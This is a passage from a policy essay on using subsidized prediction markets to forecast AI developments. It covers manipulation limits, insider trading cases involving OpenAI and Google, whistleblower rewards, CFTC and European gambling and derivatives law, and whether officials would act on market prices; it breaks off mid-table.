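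This difference arises because "Yes" is cheap when an event seems unlikely, so $1,000 can move the price further up than down. The limit would do less to stop a campaigner who wanted to exaggerate a danger than one who wanted to downplay it. It would also reduce an honest expert's reward. An expert who knew that a price of 10 cents should be 30 would earn about $1,160 on average under the limit, compared with $1,537 without it.

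A $1,000 limit would not stop people from staging minor incidents either. Someone who bought "yes" at 10 cents and then staged the incident would still make a profit of about $6,200, enough to pay for many false tips to the police.

Limits work only if one person can't open several accounts, so the exchange has to check identities. Those checks would also help investigators after a suspicious incident, but they would deter some honest traders who have good reason to stay anonymous. Polymarket's international exchange identifies traders only by their cryptocurrency wallet addresses, which makes it a poor choice for incident contracts. A sponsor should also do some policing of its own. *Polymarket Says Its Markets Reveal The Truth* (Masnick, 2026) describes a Wall Street Journal investigation into influencers hired by Polymarket who faked winning bets in their videos.

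Readers can protect themselves from brief attacks by using an average price. If the sponsor published a weekly average, an attack that lowered the price by 13 points for an hour would change the published figure by less than a tenth of a point. But the average would respond slowly to real news and would not correct distortions that last for months. Publishing an independent forecast next to the price would help more with those. Every week, the sponsor could have several AI forecasters answer each question without seeing the price, for perhaps a few dollars per question. If the forecast and the price were far apart, traders could look for a profit and officials could ask why.

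Using several settlement sources makes tampering harder if they are independent. If each of three sources has a 5% chance of being corrupted, the chance that at least two are is about 0.7%. But two incident registers that rely on the same newspaper article count as one source. Requiring all three sources to confirm an incident would be a mistake, because a trader who had bet on "no" would then need to corrupt only one. Extra sources also cost money, especially if the sponsor has to pay for separate investigations.

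The most effective protection is to refuse contracts whose outcome one person or company can decide. This costs almost nothing to administer, but it rules out contracts on release dates, company announcements and most small incidents, including many of bettors' favorite questions. A sponsor could still offer contracts on national employment and on the results of tests that an independent laboratory runs on a fixed date. For incidents, it could use the audited incident rate suggested earlier, which one false tip would hardly change.

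## Should people with inside knowledge of AI labs be allowed to trade?

A sponsor that refuses contracts whose outcome one company can decide keeps out most people who could rig a result, but not those who learn it early. An auditor knows the incident rate before it is public, and the engineers who train a model know how good it is at hacking before anyone outside the company does. Much of the information that a public sponsor wants is known only to these people, and their employers usually forbid them to trade on it. Letting them trade anyway would mean paying them to break their employment contracts, but excluding them would leave the subsidy going to people who have to guess at what insiders already know.

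### Bets on OpenAI's announcements

In February 2026 Wired reported that OpenAI had fired an employee who, according to a company executive, "used confidential OpenAI information in connection with external prediction markets" (quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*). OpenAI did not name the employee or describe the trades. This was the first confirmed case of a large technology company firing someone over prediction markets.

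The data company Unusual Whales looked for other cases in Polymarket's public ledger, judging accounts by their age, trading history and bet sizes. It flagged 77 positions in 60 wallets around OpenAI events since March 2023. In November 2023, two days after OpenAI fired Sam Altman as chief executive, someone used a new wallet to bet that he would return. The bet made more than $16,000 and was the wallet's last. In the 40 hours before OpenAI launched its web browser, bets on the right outcome from 13 new wallets totaled $309,486.

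These patterns are suspicious, but they don't prove that anyone at OpenAI traded. One person can open many wallets, so the 60 may belong to far fewer people. A count of new wallets that bet correctly doesn't show how many bet incorrectly. Rumors can also produce a cluster of correct bets. The Information reported that a handful of accounts had bet on OpenAI releasing a new language model by 13 December 2025. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December, and four of the accounts together made over $13,000. Their owners may have worked at OpenAI or just followed it closely.

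### The Google case

In May 2026, US prosecutors charged Michele Spagnuolo, a Google software engineer, with commodities fraud, wire fraud and money laundering. They allege that he looked up confidential search data, then risked about $2.75 million on Polymarket between 15 October and 4 December 2025 and made a profit of about $1.2 million (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading*). One winning bet was that the singer D4vd would be Google's most-searched person of the year, which Polymarket's price implied was very unlikely when he placed it, with a chance near zero (ABC News, *Google information security engineer charged with using inside information to make $1M*, 2026).

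A winning bet at a price near zero pays many times the stake, but the alleged profit was only about 44% of the money at risk. Most of the money therefore probably went on outcomes that other traders already thought fairly likely, so it could have corrected those prices only a little.

Spagnuolo's lawyers filed a motion to dismiss on 2 September, the latest reported step in the case. They argue that his bets were not financial contracts under US commodities law, that the United States has no authority over an Italian citizen in Zurich betting on a foreign platform, and that the information had no commercial value to Google. They do not flatly deny that he made money from internal information, according to Slashdot's *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling* (2026). The CFTC has brought a parallel case. Goldstein, Murphy and Benjamin (2026), in *Prediction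 Market Case Will Test US Insider Trading Reach*, also see the limited reach of US law as an obstacle when the trading happens abroad.

The bets had nothing to do with AI models, but the case shows how many people can be insiders. Google, which has well over 100,000 employees, said the tool was available to all of them. If a lab posts its test results on an internal page, everyone who can open the page could trade on them.

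### The case for letting insiders trade

Suppose a contract on whether a lab's next model will pass a difficult hacking test trades at 20 cents, and an engineer has already seen the model pass. If the engineer buys until the price reaches 95 cents, anyone who checks the price is warned that the model will probably pass. According to Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI*, Polymarket's chief executive, Shayne Coplan, has praised the site because it "creates this financial incentive to divulge information to the market".

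The post *How valuable are prediction markets for wake up / transparency?* expresses hope for the same effect on AI safety. It cites Joe Biden's replacement as a presidential candidate in 2024 as a big political decision that followed movements in prediction markets. Supporters can add that a confidentiality agreement protects the employer, and that the public's claim to know about a dangerous model may be stronger than the employer's claim to hide it.

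The value of an insider's trade depends on what it reveals and how early. Most of the suspicious bets on OpenAI concerned launches that the company was about to announce. Learning about a browser launch two days early doesn't help regulators make better decisions. Information about a hidden safety problem would be much more useful to the public, but a contract on it can pay out only if the problem becomes public in time to settle the contract.

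An insider can push the price the wrong way when a contract pays on public confirmation of an event rather than on the event itself. The draft incident contract pays only if one of several organizations publicly confirms a break-in by the deadline. Suppose outsiders put the chance of a break-in at 30% and expect half of all break-ins to be confirmed, so "yes" trades at 15 cents. An employee knows that a break-in has happened but thinks there is only a 10% chance that anyone will confirm it. "Yes" is worth 10 cents to her, so she sells, and the price falls to 10 cents even though the break-in has already happened.

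She could instead buy "yes" and then leak the story. In an LMSR market with *b* at $10,000, raising the price from 15 cents to 50 would cost her $5,306 and earn her a profit of $12,040 if the leak forced a confirmation. She would then profit from exposing a cover-up, much as hoped for in the post. But she would earn the same amount by leaking the full method of attack as by leaking a short description of the damage. She would also have a reason to keep quiet until she had finished buying.

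### How the subsidy reaches insiders

Suppose an LMSR market on whether a laboratory will release a model by 30 June opens at 50 cents, with *b* set at $10,000. A researcher concludes from public evidence that the chance is 60%. An employee has seen the schedule, which lists the release for 20 June, and is willing to buy until the price reaches 95 cents. The model comes out on time.

| Who trades | Researcher | Employee | Sponsor |
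|---|---|---|---|
| The researcher only | +$1,800 | – | −$1,800 |
| The researcher, then the employee | +$1,800 | +$4,600 | −$6,400 |
| The employee only | – | +$6,400 | −$6,400 |
| The employee, then the researcher, then the employee again | −$4,600 | +$11,000 | −$6,400 |

In the last row, the researcher thinks the 95-cent price is far too high and sells until it falls back to 60. The employee again buys everything the researcher sells. The sponsor has spent $6,400 to get a few days' notice of a product launch. After a few more losses like this, the researcher will probably give up on questions about release dates, and the sponsor will have lost the kind of trader it wanted to attract.

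On an exchange with an order book, the people who post offers are the first to lose money to insiders. Suppose an event has a 50% chance, and one trader in ten knows the outcome while the rest buy or sell at random. Then 55% of buyers will be right, because insiders buy only when "yes" will win. To break even, a market maker must therefore sell at 55 cents and, by the same reasoning, buy at 45. If three traders in ten know the outcome, the prices become 65 and 35 cents. A researcher who puts the chance at 60% would buy at 55 cents but wouldn't trade at 65 or 35.

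A sponsor could use liquidity rewards to hold the offers at 45 and 55 cents even if three in ten traders were insiders. The market makers would then lose an average of 10 cents per contract, so the rewards would have to cover $1,000 for every 10,000 contracts. That money would pass through the market makers to the insiders.

Defenders of insider trading can reply that the sponsor wanted information and got it. That is a fair answer when the information is important and would otherwise have come out much later, but a poor one for release dates, which an employee may also be able to shift by a few days to win a bet. The post also raises a longer-term concern that trading could concentrate wealth inside the labs, which have better information and better AI traders. A ban on insiders should therefore cover the labs' own accounts as well as their employees'.

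### Officials and outside testers

The first person criminally prosecuted for insider trading on prediction markets is a soldier, Gannon Van Dyke. Prosecutors say he helped plan the January 2026 raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and turned $33,934 into more than $400,000 by betting on it. He has pleaded not guilty, and jury selection began on 7 December, according to Inquisitr's *Soldier Gannon Van Dyke goes on trial accused of winning $400,000* (2026). His lawyers suggest he could have relied on public information.

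They also wanted to argue that he had kept his nondisclosure agreements, since he told nobody about the raid. The judge ruled that this is no defense to insider trading. Debevoise's *Polymarket Insider Trading Charges Illustrate DOJ and CFTC Prediction Markets Enforcement Strategy* (2026) explains that the CFTC's parallel case is its first use of the "Eddie Murphy Rule", which covers the misuse of confidential government information. A safety institute should therefore forbid its staff both to talk about what they learn and to trade on it.

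Testers would have a considerable incentive to trade on what they see. If a subsidized contract on whether any model will solve the Zero Energy network this year stood at 20 cents, a tester who had just watched a model solve it could raise the price to 95 cents and make about $15,600 with *b* at $10,000. The public, having paid for the test, would pay the tester again for the result. A tester who had bet on "no" would have a reason to end a run early or delay publishing the result.

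The sponsor's trading ban should cover everyone who runs the tests, audits the laboratories, edits the incident register or judges disputes, as well as the officials who set up the markets. An official who knows when a market will open and at what price could be the first to profit if that price is obviously wrong. The ban has to extend to related bets, because a tester who knows that an unreleased model is excellent could buy a contract on the Arena ranking instead. Passing tips to friends or relatives should count as a breach.

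The ban can be narrower for laboratory employees. An engineer may have a well-founded opinion about how many paralegals will have jobs in 2030, but has no early access to the government's statistics and can't change them. Fradkin and Karger are considering a ban on all employees of leading AI companies, which would exclude some of the best-informed traders from contracts on employment. Such a ban makes much more sense for contracts on a laboratory's models or accidents.

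### Can an exchange keep them out?

Kalshi opened more than 200 investigations into possible insider trading in 2025 and says it passed that number in the first quarter of 2026, according to ABC News' *'Survival is at stake'* (2026). For election contracts, Kalshi compares its customers' names with federal records of salaried campaign staff. Its head of enforcement says this has prevented hundreds of cases.

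No equivalent public list of AI researchers exists. The laboratories would have to give the exchange a confidential list of employees and contractors, and keep it up to date. A sponsor could make this a condition of accepting a laboratory's money, but a researcher could still ask a cousin to place the bet. The list would be useless on Polymarket's international exchange, where most traders are anonymous. Polymarket says that it flagged Van Dyke's trades to the authorities, so anonymous traders can be caught, but only after the sponsor's money has gone.

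### Whistleblowing and required disclosure

An employee who knows about a hidden danger can also report it. An official can infer from a price that somebody is worried or bluffing, but a whistleblower can hand over test records and answer questions. Whistleblowers can also report something that no market contract covers. California's SB 53 forbids frontier developers to punish safety staff for reporting a catastrophic danger to the authorities.

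Protection from punishment gives employees little incentive to report, but a sponsor could add a reward. The CFTC already pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money it collects in cases where the penalties exceed $1 million. A foundation could set aside $100,000 for the first employee whose report of a concealed AI incident is confirmed by an independent investigator. Like an LMSR sponsor, the foundation would keep its money if nobody had anything to reveal. The reward would be about eight times the $12,040 that the employee in the earlier example could make by trading, and she wouldn't need to put up $5,306 first. Investigating false reports would add to the foundation's costs.

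Trading can also damage a whistleblower's credibility. If an engineer accuses a laboratory of hiding a break-in and turns out to have bet on it, the laboratory can use the bet to cast doubt on the accusation.

Required disclosure makes the company responsible for reporting, so it doesn't depend on one employee's courage. But the duty covers only the events listed in the law, and a company can't report an accident it hasn't found. Employees in an insider market can't trade on an undetected accident either.

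Neither method is much use for collecting opinions. An engineer who suspects that the next model will be far better at hacking has no violation to report, and the company has no incident to disclose. A market can reward that engineer for being right, which is the best reason to look for a safe way to let insiders trade.

### Delays, labels and internal markets

An exchange could delay employees' orders by 30 days. This would have ruled out the bets placed in the 40 hours before OpenAI's browser launch, while an engineer with an opinion about the next two years would lose little by waiting. The Google engineer's alleged trading began 50 days before the results came out, however, so his earliest orders would still have gone through. The exchange would also have to keep waiting orders secret, or other traders would buy ahead of them. Any urgent warning conveyed by employees' trades would arrive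 a month late.

A sponsor could instead let employees trade openly, with their employer's permission, through accounts that carry the company's name. US law already requires directors and senior executives of listed companies to publish their trades in the company's shares, usually within two business days. Named accounts would let other traders see that a purchase came from inside the laboratory and decide how much to trust it. But few people would bet that their employer's next model will fail a safety test if their employer could see the bet. The price would therefore reflect good news from inside the company but miss much of the bad news. Hiding individual names would help in a large company, but would make little difference in a team of six.

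A third approach is for laboratories to run internal markets and publish the prices. Google already has an internal prediction market. Employees would trade with play money or stakes supplied by the company, so no outsider would lose money to them, and because the company consented, they would not be breaching their contracts. With *b* at $1,000, twenty questions that open at 50% would cost the company at most about $13,900. An employee who correctly moved a price from 50% to 90% would gain about $370 on average, which is little reason to falsify a test but may be enough to persuade employees to share opinions they already hold.

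The company would still have an interest in the answers. Managers could choose flattering questions, find out who had bet against the firm, or stop publishing when a price became embarrassing. An outside body should run the market, hide the traders' identities from management, and fix the questions and publication dates a year ahead. Some prices would also help rivals and criminals, such as one estimating the chance that a particular unreleased model can break into a well-defended network. If five laboratories took part, a safety institute could see each one's price and publish only the average.

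## Which of these markets would the law allow?

A laboratory can let its staff trade with play money without asking a financial regulator. If outsiders risk their own money, US law usually requires an exchange registered with the CFTC. The Commodity Exchange Act, which the CFTC enforces, treats a contract as a "swap" if its payment depends on an event with "a potential financial, economic, or commercial consequence". The general public may trade swaps only on a registered exchange. Most AI contracts should fit the definition, because a model's release can move share prices and accidents cost money.

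An exchange can list a contract on its own certification, but Congress lets the CFTC bar a contract that involves terrorism, assassination, war, gaming or activity that is illegal under any federal or state law, if it finds the contract contrary to the public interest. The CFTC can also add similar activities to this list by rule.

In 2024 the agency proposed using this power to ban whole categories of contracts. It withdrew that proposal in February 2026, under a new chairman, and on 4 December it approved a rule that calls for decisions about particular contracts instead. The new rule takes effect 60 days after the Federal Register publishes it, according to CoinLab's *CFTC finalizes public-interest test for prediction markets* (2026), so it can't take effect before February 2027.

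### What the December rule says

The rule defines "involve" narrowly. Gayed (2026) reports in *The CFTC Just Wrote the Prediction-Market Rulebook* that a contract involves a listed activity only if its settlement depends on something that happens within that activity. The CFTC proposed the same test in June and gave examples. A contract on whether Iran starts an armed conflict in the Strait of Hormuz involves war, but one on how much crude oil passes through the strait does not, even though a war would reduce the flow. A contract on whether someone will commit murder involves unlawful activity, but one on whether a court will convict a financier of fraud does not, because a conviction is a lawful act.

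In earlier orders, the CFTC asked whether *trading* a contract amounted to gaming or broke state law. By that reasoning, every event contract is suspect, since all of them stake money on an uncertain outcome. A federal court rejected that reasoning in 2024, when Kalshi challenged a ban on its election contracts.

According to EconoTimes' *CFTC Establishes 90-Day Review Process for Certain Event Contracts* (2026), when a contract does involve a listed activity, the CFTC weighs several factors together: the contract's value for hedging and price discovery, the reliability of its settlement, the risk of manipulation or market disruption, the possible misuse of confidential information, and the strain on the exchange's compliance systems. The agency expects the overwhelming majority of contracts that settle directly on terrorism, assassination or war to fail this review.

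Suppose an exchange lists a contract on 1 March 2027. The CFTC has until 11 March to open a review. If it opens one on that last day, it must send its written concerns by 26 March, and the exchange can answer by 10 April with changes or safeguards. The head of the agency's market oversight division can make a recommendation by 10 May, the exchange can reply by 20 May, and the commissioners can issue an order by 9 June. Only the exchange can ask for or agree to an extension. If the commissioners issue no order, the contract stays listed.

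People can trade during a review because the Act doesn't let the CFTC force an exchange to suspend the contract, according to the June proposal. If the contract is later banned, everyone's positions would be closed out, and a researcher who had spent weeks on a question could lose the reward. A sponsor can avoid this by having the exchange seek approval before listing, which existing rules permit. The sponsor should also watch what other exchanges list. The proposal allows one order to cover a group of similar contracts, so a tasteless contract on AI attacks could get a careful one banned too.

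Critics of the CFTC wanted a stricter rule. Eight senators asked it to prohibit contracts on elections, war, terrorism and sport outright. Shaw (2026), in *The CFTC Is Tying Its Own Hands on Prediction Markets*, accuses it of misapplying the Act and burdening itself with unnecessary procedure. The complaint has some merit, because an objectionable contract could trade for three months before the agency ordered its removal. A sponsor of AI contracts still does better under the new rule than under a categorical ban, because it can argue that a particular forecast is worth having. But the agency reversed its position within two years, and the next chairman could change the rule again before a five-year contract ends.

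### Four AI contracts under the rule

The CFTC did not write the rule for AI. The answers below are inferences from its wording and from the June examples.

| Contract | Does it involve a listed activity? | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| A model scores 90% on ARC-AGI-3 | Probably not | The exchange can list it |
| A named company releases a model by 30 June | No | The exchange can list it, if it can show that the contract is hard to manipulate |
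| Criminals use AI to shut down a hospital's computers | Yes, unlawful activity | Uncertain, with most factors against it |
| A political group uses AI to make a biological weapon and kills ten people | Yes, terrorism or unlawful activity | The CFTC almost certainly bars it |

**The benchmark score.** ARC-AGI-3 consists of games, and gaming is on the list. But the rule covers activities that people carry out for recreation or entertainment, under established rules, with measurable results that depend on luck, skill or athletic ability, whereas ARC Prize runs its games to measure AI models. A contract on a televised chess match between a model and a grandmaster would be closer to that definition, but it might still be allowed, since the CFTC doesn't object to every contract on a game. It objects much more strongly to contracts on games of pure chance, such as roulette. Mayer Brown's *Sports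 Speculation and the Public Interest* (2026) says the June proposal considered these highly likely to fail because they provide no useful information.

Markets on tests of dangerous abilities would probably be legal too. The owner of the Zero Energy network permits models to break into it, so the break-in is not a crime.

**The release date.** The Congressional Research Service's *CFTC Issues Proposed Rule Regarding Prediction Markets* notes that exchanges already offer contracts on the release dates of video games and albums. Launching a product is not on the list. But the Act's general requirements allow an exchange to list only contracts that are not readily susceptible to manipulation, which is a difficulty here because one company picks the date and hundreds of its employees may know it. One of the Act's definitions also covers only events beyond the control of the parties to the contract,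 which is another reason to keep the company and its staff out of the market.

**The cyberattack.** The contract's chances depend heavily on who carries out the attack. The June proposal counts cyberterrorism as terrorism. Its example is a contract on whether a state-sponsored or politically motivated cyberattack will shut down electricity transmission in New York for more than 24 hours, which is close to what an AI safety sponsor might write. The CFTC expects that such a contract would almost certainly fail its review. An attack by an ordinary ransom gang is unlawful activity but not terrorism, so the CFTC would weigh the factors without that expectation. An exchange could point out that insurers and hospitals would use the contract to hedge. But the attackers know their own plans, victims often hide what happened, and a trader could cause a small attack cheaply.

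The contract in the New York example also required the government's cybersecurity agency to attribute the attack, and the CFTC still classed it as involving terrorism. Official confirmation therefore makes a contract easier to settle but doesn't change the activity it involves.

The draft incident contract on interrupted services has a better chance, because it excludes break-ins that the agent's operator intended. The main federal hacking law punishes people who intentionally gain access without permission, so a break-in that nobody intended may not be a crime under it. But the exclusion would not cover a foreign intelligence service hijacking a supplier's AI agent and using it to close a hospital, because the operator would not have intended that. Under the June proposal, a contract involves terrorism, war or assassination if any event that could settle it does, unless the terms exclude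 that event. A contract on whether Nicolás Maduro leaves office therefore involves assassination, but one limited to electoral defeat, resignation, constitutional removal, a negotiated departure or natural death does not.

The sponsor could add a sentence: "Access that any person directed or intended, including by taking control of the agent, does not count." The judges would then have to rule out a hidden attacker before paying anyone, which would slow settlement.

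A sponsor might also avoid the problem by settling the contract on a measurement, as the oil contract does, such as how many hours hospitals in one state will spend turning away ambulances because of computer failures. It is unclear whether this would work. Under the proposal, a contract on whether Iran's uranium enrichment plants stay functional involves war, because war is one way they could stop functioning, but a contract on oil shipments doesn't. The hospital contract resembles the oil contract because it measures ordinary activity, but it also resembles the enrichment contract because an attack could decide the result.

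Rewording the contract on a biological attack is unlikely to make it lawful. If it covered ten deaths from an engineered pathogen without mentioning who released it, a terrorist attack could still trigger payment. If it excluded every deliberate release, traders would be forecasting laboratory accidents instead. The sponsor could list a contract on whether an AI model will help novices complete harmless laboratory tasks in a controlled trial. The trial would be legal, and traders would be forecasting an ability that attackers might use.

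A contract on the government's response, such as whether it will issue an emergency order about AI agents, should also be acceptable. In the June examples, a contract on new airport screening procedures does not count as involving terrorism. The price of the contract on AI agents would reflect the politics of the response as well as the danger.

The contracts on employment that Fradkin and Benzell want carry the least legal risk. The Act exempts changes in macroeconomic measures from the CFTC's special power, and according to Mayer Brown, the June proposal would also exclude economic indicators from the review.

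### Names, rewards and bonuses

On 23 November 2026 the CFTC approved a separate rule on what exchanges must report. From 29 January 2027, event contracts fall under the reporting system for futures, and exchanges must collect data on traders' identities, according to Tupikova's *CFTC Finalises Event Contract Data Reporting Rule* (2026). CoinLab's *CFTC finalizes event-contract reporting rule, ends no-action relief* (2026) explains that the new system replaces no-action relief the agency's staff had granted since 2017.

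This makes it more practical to ban laboratory employees from trading, though exchanges would still need staff lists from the laboratories. The rule doesn't apply to Polymarket's international exchange.

A subsidy can require its own regulatory filing. Law360's *CFTC Flags Lapses In Event Contract Filings On Incentives* reports that CFTC staff had noticed more deficient filings for incentive programs on event contracts and had set out what an exchange must do when it certifies such a program. A donor's pool of liquidity rewards on a US exchange would probably count as one, so the sponsor should allow time for the filing and make sure the exchange describes the sponsor's role accurately.

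On 3 December, the CFTC proposed a further rule to restrict undisclosed promotion by influencers, "risk-free" bonuses and trading with credit cards. The replication markets' organizers supplied traders' stakes in their own markets. A sponsor that wanted to do the same on a commercial exchange would need to check whether the limits on bonuses would apply.

### The quarrel with the states

CFTC approval may not be enough, because many states regard these exchanges as unlicensed gambling businesses. California has become the fourteenth state to sue Kalshi. The CFTC argues that Congress gave it "exclusive jurisdiction" over contracts on registered exchanges in order to end a patchwork of state rules. In *KalshiEX v. Flaherty* (2026), the appeals court for New Jersey and its neighbors agreed that this was the law's purpose, but federal appeals courts are divided on whether state gambling laws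 still apply.

In October the CFTC tried to strengthen its position by publishing a rule that takes licensed sportsbooks out of the definition of a swap and proposing another that would add event contracts to it (Tupikova, 2026, *CFTC Carves Licensed Sportsbooks Out of the Swap Definition*). Without the exception, the agency's theory would imply that every sportsbook in Nevada has been selling swaps illegally, because it treats a bet on a football match as a swap whenever the match has economic consequences. Law360's *CFTC Proposes Rules To Codify Prediction Market Authority* describes the October package as an attempt to confirm that states cannot regulate sports, politics and culture contracts. However, the courts will have the final say on the extent of the agency's powers.

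The December rule does nothing to resolve the dispute. DeFi Rate's *CFTC Prediction Markets Rule Defines Gaming* made the same point about the June version.

The argument is mostly about sport, but its outcome could also restrict AI contracts. New Hampshire, for example, defines gambling as risking something of value on "a future contingent event" outside one's control, which describes a bet on an AI benchmark as well as one on a football match. If the states win because a match has too little economic consequence for a contract on it to count as a swap, contracts on AI and employment could still be allowed. If they win because federal law doesn't displace state gambling law at all, those contracts would need state permission too.

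A sponsor therefore has to decide in advance what happens if a court closes the exchange to residents of some states. If the court allowed it, letting those residents keep their contracts until settlement, without buying more, would be fairer than forcing them to sell at the latest price.

### Markets that avoid the exchanges

Some designs avoid most of this law. In many states, gambling requires a payment to take part, an element of chance and a prize. A play-money market that charges nothing and gives no prizes lacks at least two of these. But the play money must not be exchangeable for cash. California has banned online sweepstakes casinos, where customers play with one currency for fun and another that they can exchange for money.

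A tournament can offer cash prizes if entry is free, and forecasters who win over dozens of questions can reasonably claim skill. A closed market for officials can run on points, as the US intelligence agencies' market did. Federal employees generally may not gamble on duty or on government property, so real stakes would be a mistake even if every question were harmless.

Some universities have run markets under a promise from CFTC staff not to recommend legal action. The staff gave one to the Iowa Electronic Markets in the early 1990s. The University of Iowa runs the exchange for research and teaching, makes no profit from it, and limits each trader to $500. In 2014 the staff gave a similar promise to Victoria University of Wellington, in New Zealand, for a political market called PredictIt, which could admit up to 5,000 traders per contract, each with up to $850 at stake.

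The staff can withdraw such a promise, as they did with PredictIt in August 2022, when they told the market to close by the following February. Traders and academics sued, and a federal appeals court sided with them in 2023. In 2025 the CFTC agreed to new terms that removed the limit on the number of traders and raised each person's maximum stake to $3,500. PredictIt's operator also obtained a full exchange licence that year. A market on AI would need its own promise, and a letter from federal staff wouldn't protect it from a state prosecutor.

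Small stakes reduce accuracy less than one might expect. The expert in the earlier LMSR example knew that a price of 10 cents should be 30. Under Iowa's $500 limit, the expert could raise it only to about 14 cents, but would still earn about $740 on average, roughly half the reward without a limit. Several such traders could together raise the price to 30 cents, and PredictIt's $3,500 limit would let one trader do so alone.

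A market for institutions is also possible. US law lets companies and very rich individuals trade swaps with one another off the public exchanges, although a platform that brings many of them together needs a different registration. Insurers and hospital groups could use such a market to hedge against AI failures. But nurses and most engineers could not join, so the sponsor would lose much of the private knowledge it hoped to buy.

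### Can an agency spend money this way?

A federal agency may spend money only on the purposes Congress provided the money for. Congress doesn't have to mention prediction markets, but the agency must show that the spending contributes to something Congress funded. This was easy for IARPA, which exists to pay for research. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department office that tests AI models, could easily defend paying for a benchmark run whose result also settles a contract. Paying traders to bet on the result is harder to defend, unless the market is itself an experiment in forecasting.

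Another law, the Antideficiency Act, forbids officials to commit money that Congress has not yet provided, so an agency cannot make an open-ended promise to cover a market's losses. The LMSR helps because it fixes the maximum loss in advance. Ten markets that open at 50%, each with *b* at $10,000, can cost the agency at most about $69,300, which it can set aside on the first day. A promise to pay 4% interest on traders' positions has no such limit unless the agency also caps deposits.

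An agency that runs the market maker itself might have to budget for much more than its net loss. Suppose traders push one of those ten markets from 50 cents to 99. They pay about $39,100 and, if they are right, collect about $46,000, so the sponsor loses only about $6,800. But officials who receive money for the government must normally hand it to the Treasury, so the agency might have to find the whole $46,000 in its own budget. That amount keeps growing as the price approaches $1. A grant to a university or nonprofit that runs the market and holds the traders' money should avoid this problem, as long as the agency's lawyers agree that the market belongs to the grantee.

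Congress also makes much of its funding available for only one year. An agency would therefore have to commit the full subsidy for a five-year contract at the start, and could not count on adding to it later.

Prizes are much simpler. A 2010 law lets the head of any federal agency hold prize competitions, and money Congress provides for the prizes stays available until the agency spends it. The agency must have the money before it announces a prize. The main drawback for AI forecasting is that only US citizens, permanent residents and US-based organizations can win, which would exclude British testers and Chinese engineers.

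Foundations have more freedom, but under US tax law a private foundation that makes a grant to a commercial exchange must monitor how the exchange spends it and report to the IRS. Paying a nonprofit to write questions and run a tournament would involve less supervision.

### Britain

In Britain, the first law to consider is the Gambling Act 2005, which covers bets on the outcome of any event, the likelihood of anything happening, and whether something is true. An exchange that matches people who want to bet against each other can operate with a betting intermediary's licence, as Betfair has for years. The Act has no equivalent of the CFTC's list of forbidden subjects, so a licensed exchange could probably offer contracts on benchmark scores and release dates. Contracts on attacks might also be legal, but the Gambling Commission, which regulates these exchanges, would be unlikely to welcome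 them. The Commission can cancel a bet that it finds substantially unfair, which gives a sponsor some protection if an insider wins.

Financial law applies instead when a contract counts as a derivative. A contract that pays a fixed sum if a price or statistic passes a set level is a binary option. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority has banned firms from selling binary options to ordinary consumers since April 2019. The ban followed heavy losses and widespread fraud in bets, often lasting a few minutes, on share prices and currencies.

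Britain's definition of a derivative, inherited from EU law, includes contracts on official economic statistics. The contracts on employment statistics that are legally safest in the United States could therefore be closed to the British public, while a contract on a chatbot ranking would need only a gambling licence. This is an inference from the definitions, so a sponsor would want a ruling before listing either contract.

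A forecasting tournament would be easier to run legally. Under the Gambling Act, guessing an outcome to win a prize counts as a bet only if the entrant has to pay to take part, so a ministry could offer cash prizes as long as entry was free. It would still need Treasury consent, which departments must seek for anything "novel, contentious or repercussive", because a subsidy for bets on AI accidents would meet at least two of those criteria.

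### The European Union

The EU's financial regulator temporarily banned the sale of binary options to ordinary investors in July 2018. The ban lapsed a year later, but national regulators replaced it with their own. Professional investors can still trade binary options. Contracts on official statistics are the most exposed to these bans, for the same reason as in Britain.

Contracts outside financial law fall under gambling law, which each member state writes for itself. An investment firm licensed in one country can serve the whole EU, but a bookmaker licensed in Malta can't rely on that licence in France. Polymarket blocked French users in 2024 after France's gambling regulator began looking into it, and Romania blacklisted the site in 2025. Some countries allow online betting only on sport and racing, so an exchange could not get permission for an AI contract there.

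A European sponsor would therefore have to either limit its market to professionals or research the law separately in each country it wanted to include. The European Commission already awards prizes for research and innovation, and a tournament with free entry and cash prizes would let it ask the same questions in all 27 EU countries with far less legal work.

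## Would officials act on the prices?

A market or tournament can be legal and accurate and still waste public money if it doesn't improve anyone's decisions. Suppose an AI agent might shut down a hospital network next year, which would cost $100 million, and a $10 million precaution would prevent it. The precaution is worth buying if the chance of a shutdown is above 10%. The agency in charge thinks the chance is 8%, so it does nothing and accepts an expected loss of $8 million.

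Now suppose a prediction market is equally likely to move to 3% or 13% before the agency has to decide. At 3% the agency would still do nothing and expect to lose $3 million. At 13% it would spend the $10 million. The average cost is $6.5 million, compared with $8 million without the market, so the market is worth $1.5 million. A market that moved only between 7% and 9% would be worth nothing, even if every price were exactly right, because the agency would do nothing at either price.

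| Information before the decision | What the agency does | Expected cost | Value of the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own estimate of 8% | Nothing | $8 million | – |
| A price of 7% or 9% | Nothing | $8 million | None |
| A price of 3% or 13% | Buys the precaution at 13% | $6.5 million | $1.5 million |
| Certainty | Buys the precaution only if the shutdown is coming | $0.8 million | $7.2 million |

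The subsidy could be small by comparison. An LMSR market that opened at 8 cents, with *b* at $100,000, would cost its sponsor at most about $28,000 on average if the opening price was right, and never more than about $253,000. But the $1.5 million figure depends on the agency buying the precaution whenever the price passes 10 cents. If the agency bought it only one time in five, the market would be worth $300,000.

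The Federation of American Scientists' *Collaborative Intelligence* quotes Jason Matheny, the chief executive of RAND, as calling the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan multi-trillion-dollar decisions, and as saying that a one-point gain in the accuracy of forecasts about such strategies would be worth tens of billions. That matches one percent of several trillion dollars, but savings don't rise in proportion to accuracy. A one-point improvement helps only when it changes whether officials act, and in most decisions it won't.

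### The market that analysts ignored

The best evidence on official use comes from the classified market that US intelligence agencies ran for about ten years. It collected some 190,000 forecasts from 4,300 people. One person interviewed for *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, 2022) said analysts cited its output in only 10 to 20 finished intelligence estimates. None of the study's interviewees knew of any attempt to use the polls from IARPA's ACE contest in a finished report, although the agencies did circulate the winning team's training course.

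Samotin and colleagues interviewed 25 national security professionals who knew these programmes. They asked how a new forecasting scheme could continue beyond its research phase, then sorted the answers by the obstacle each implied.

| Obstacle | Share of interviewees |
|---|---|
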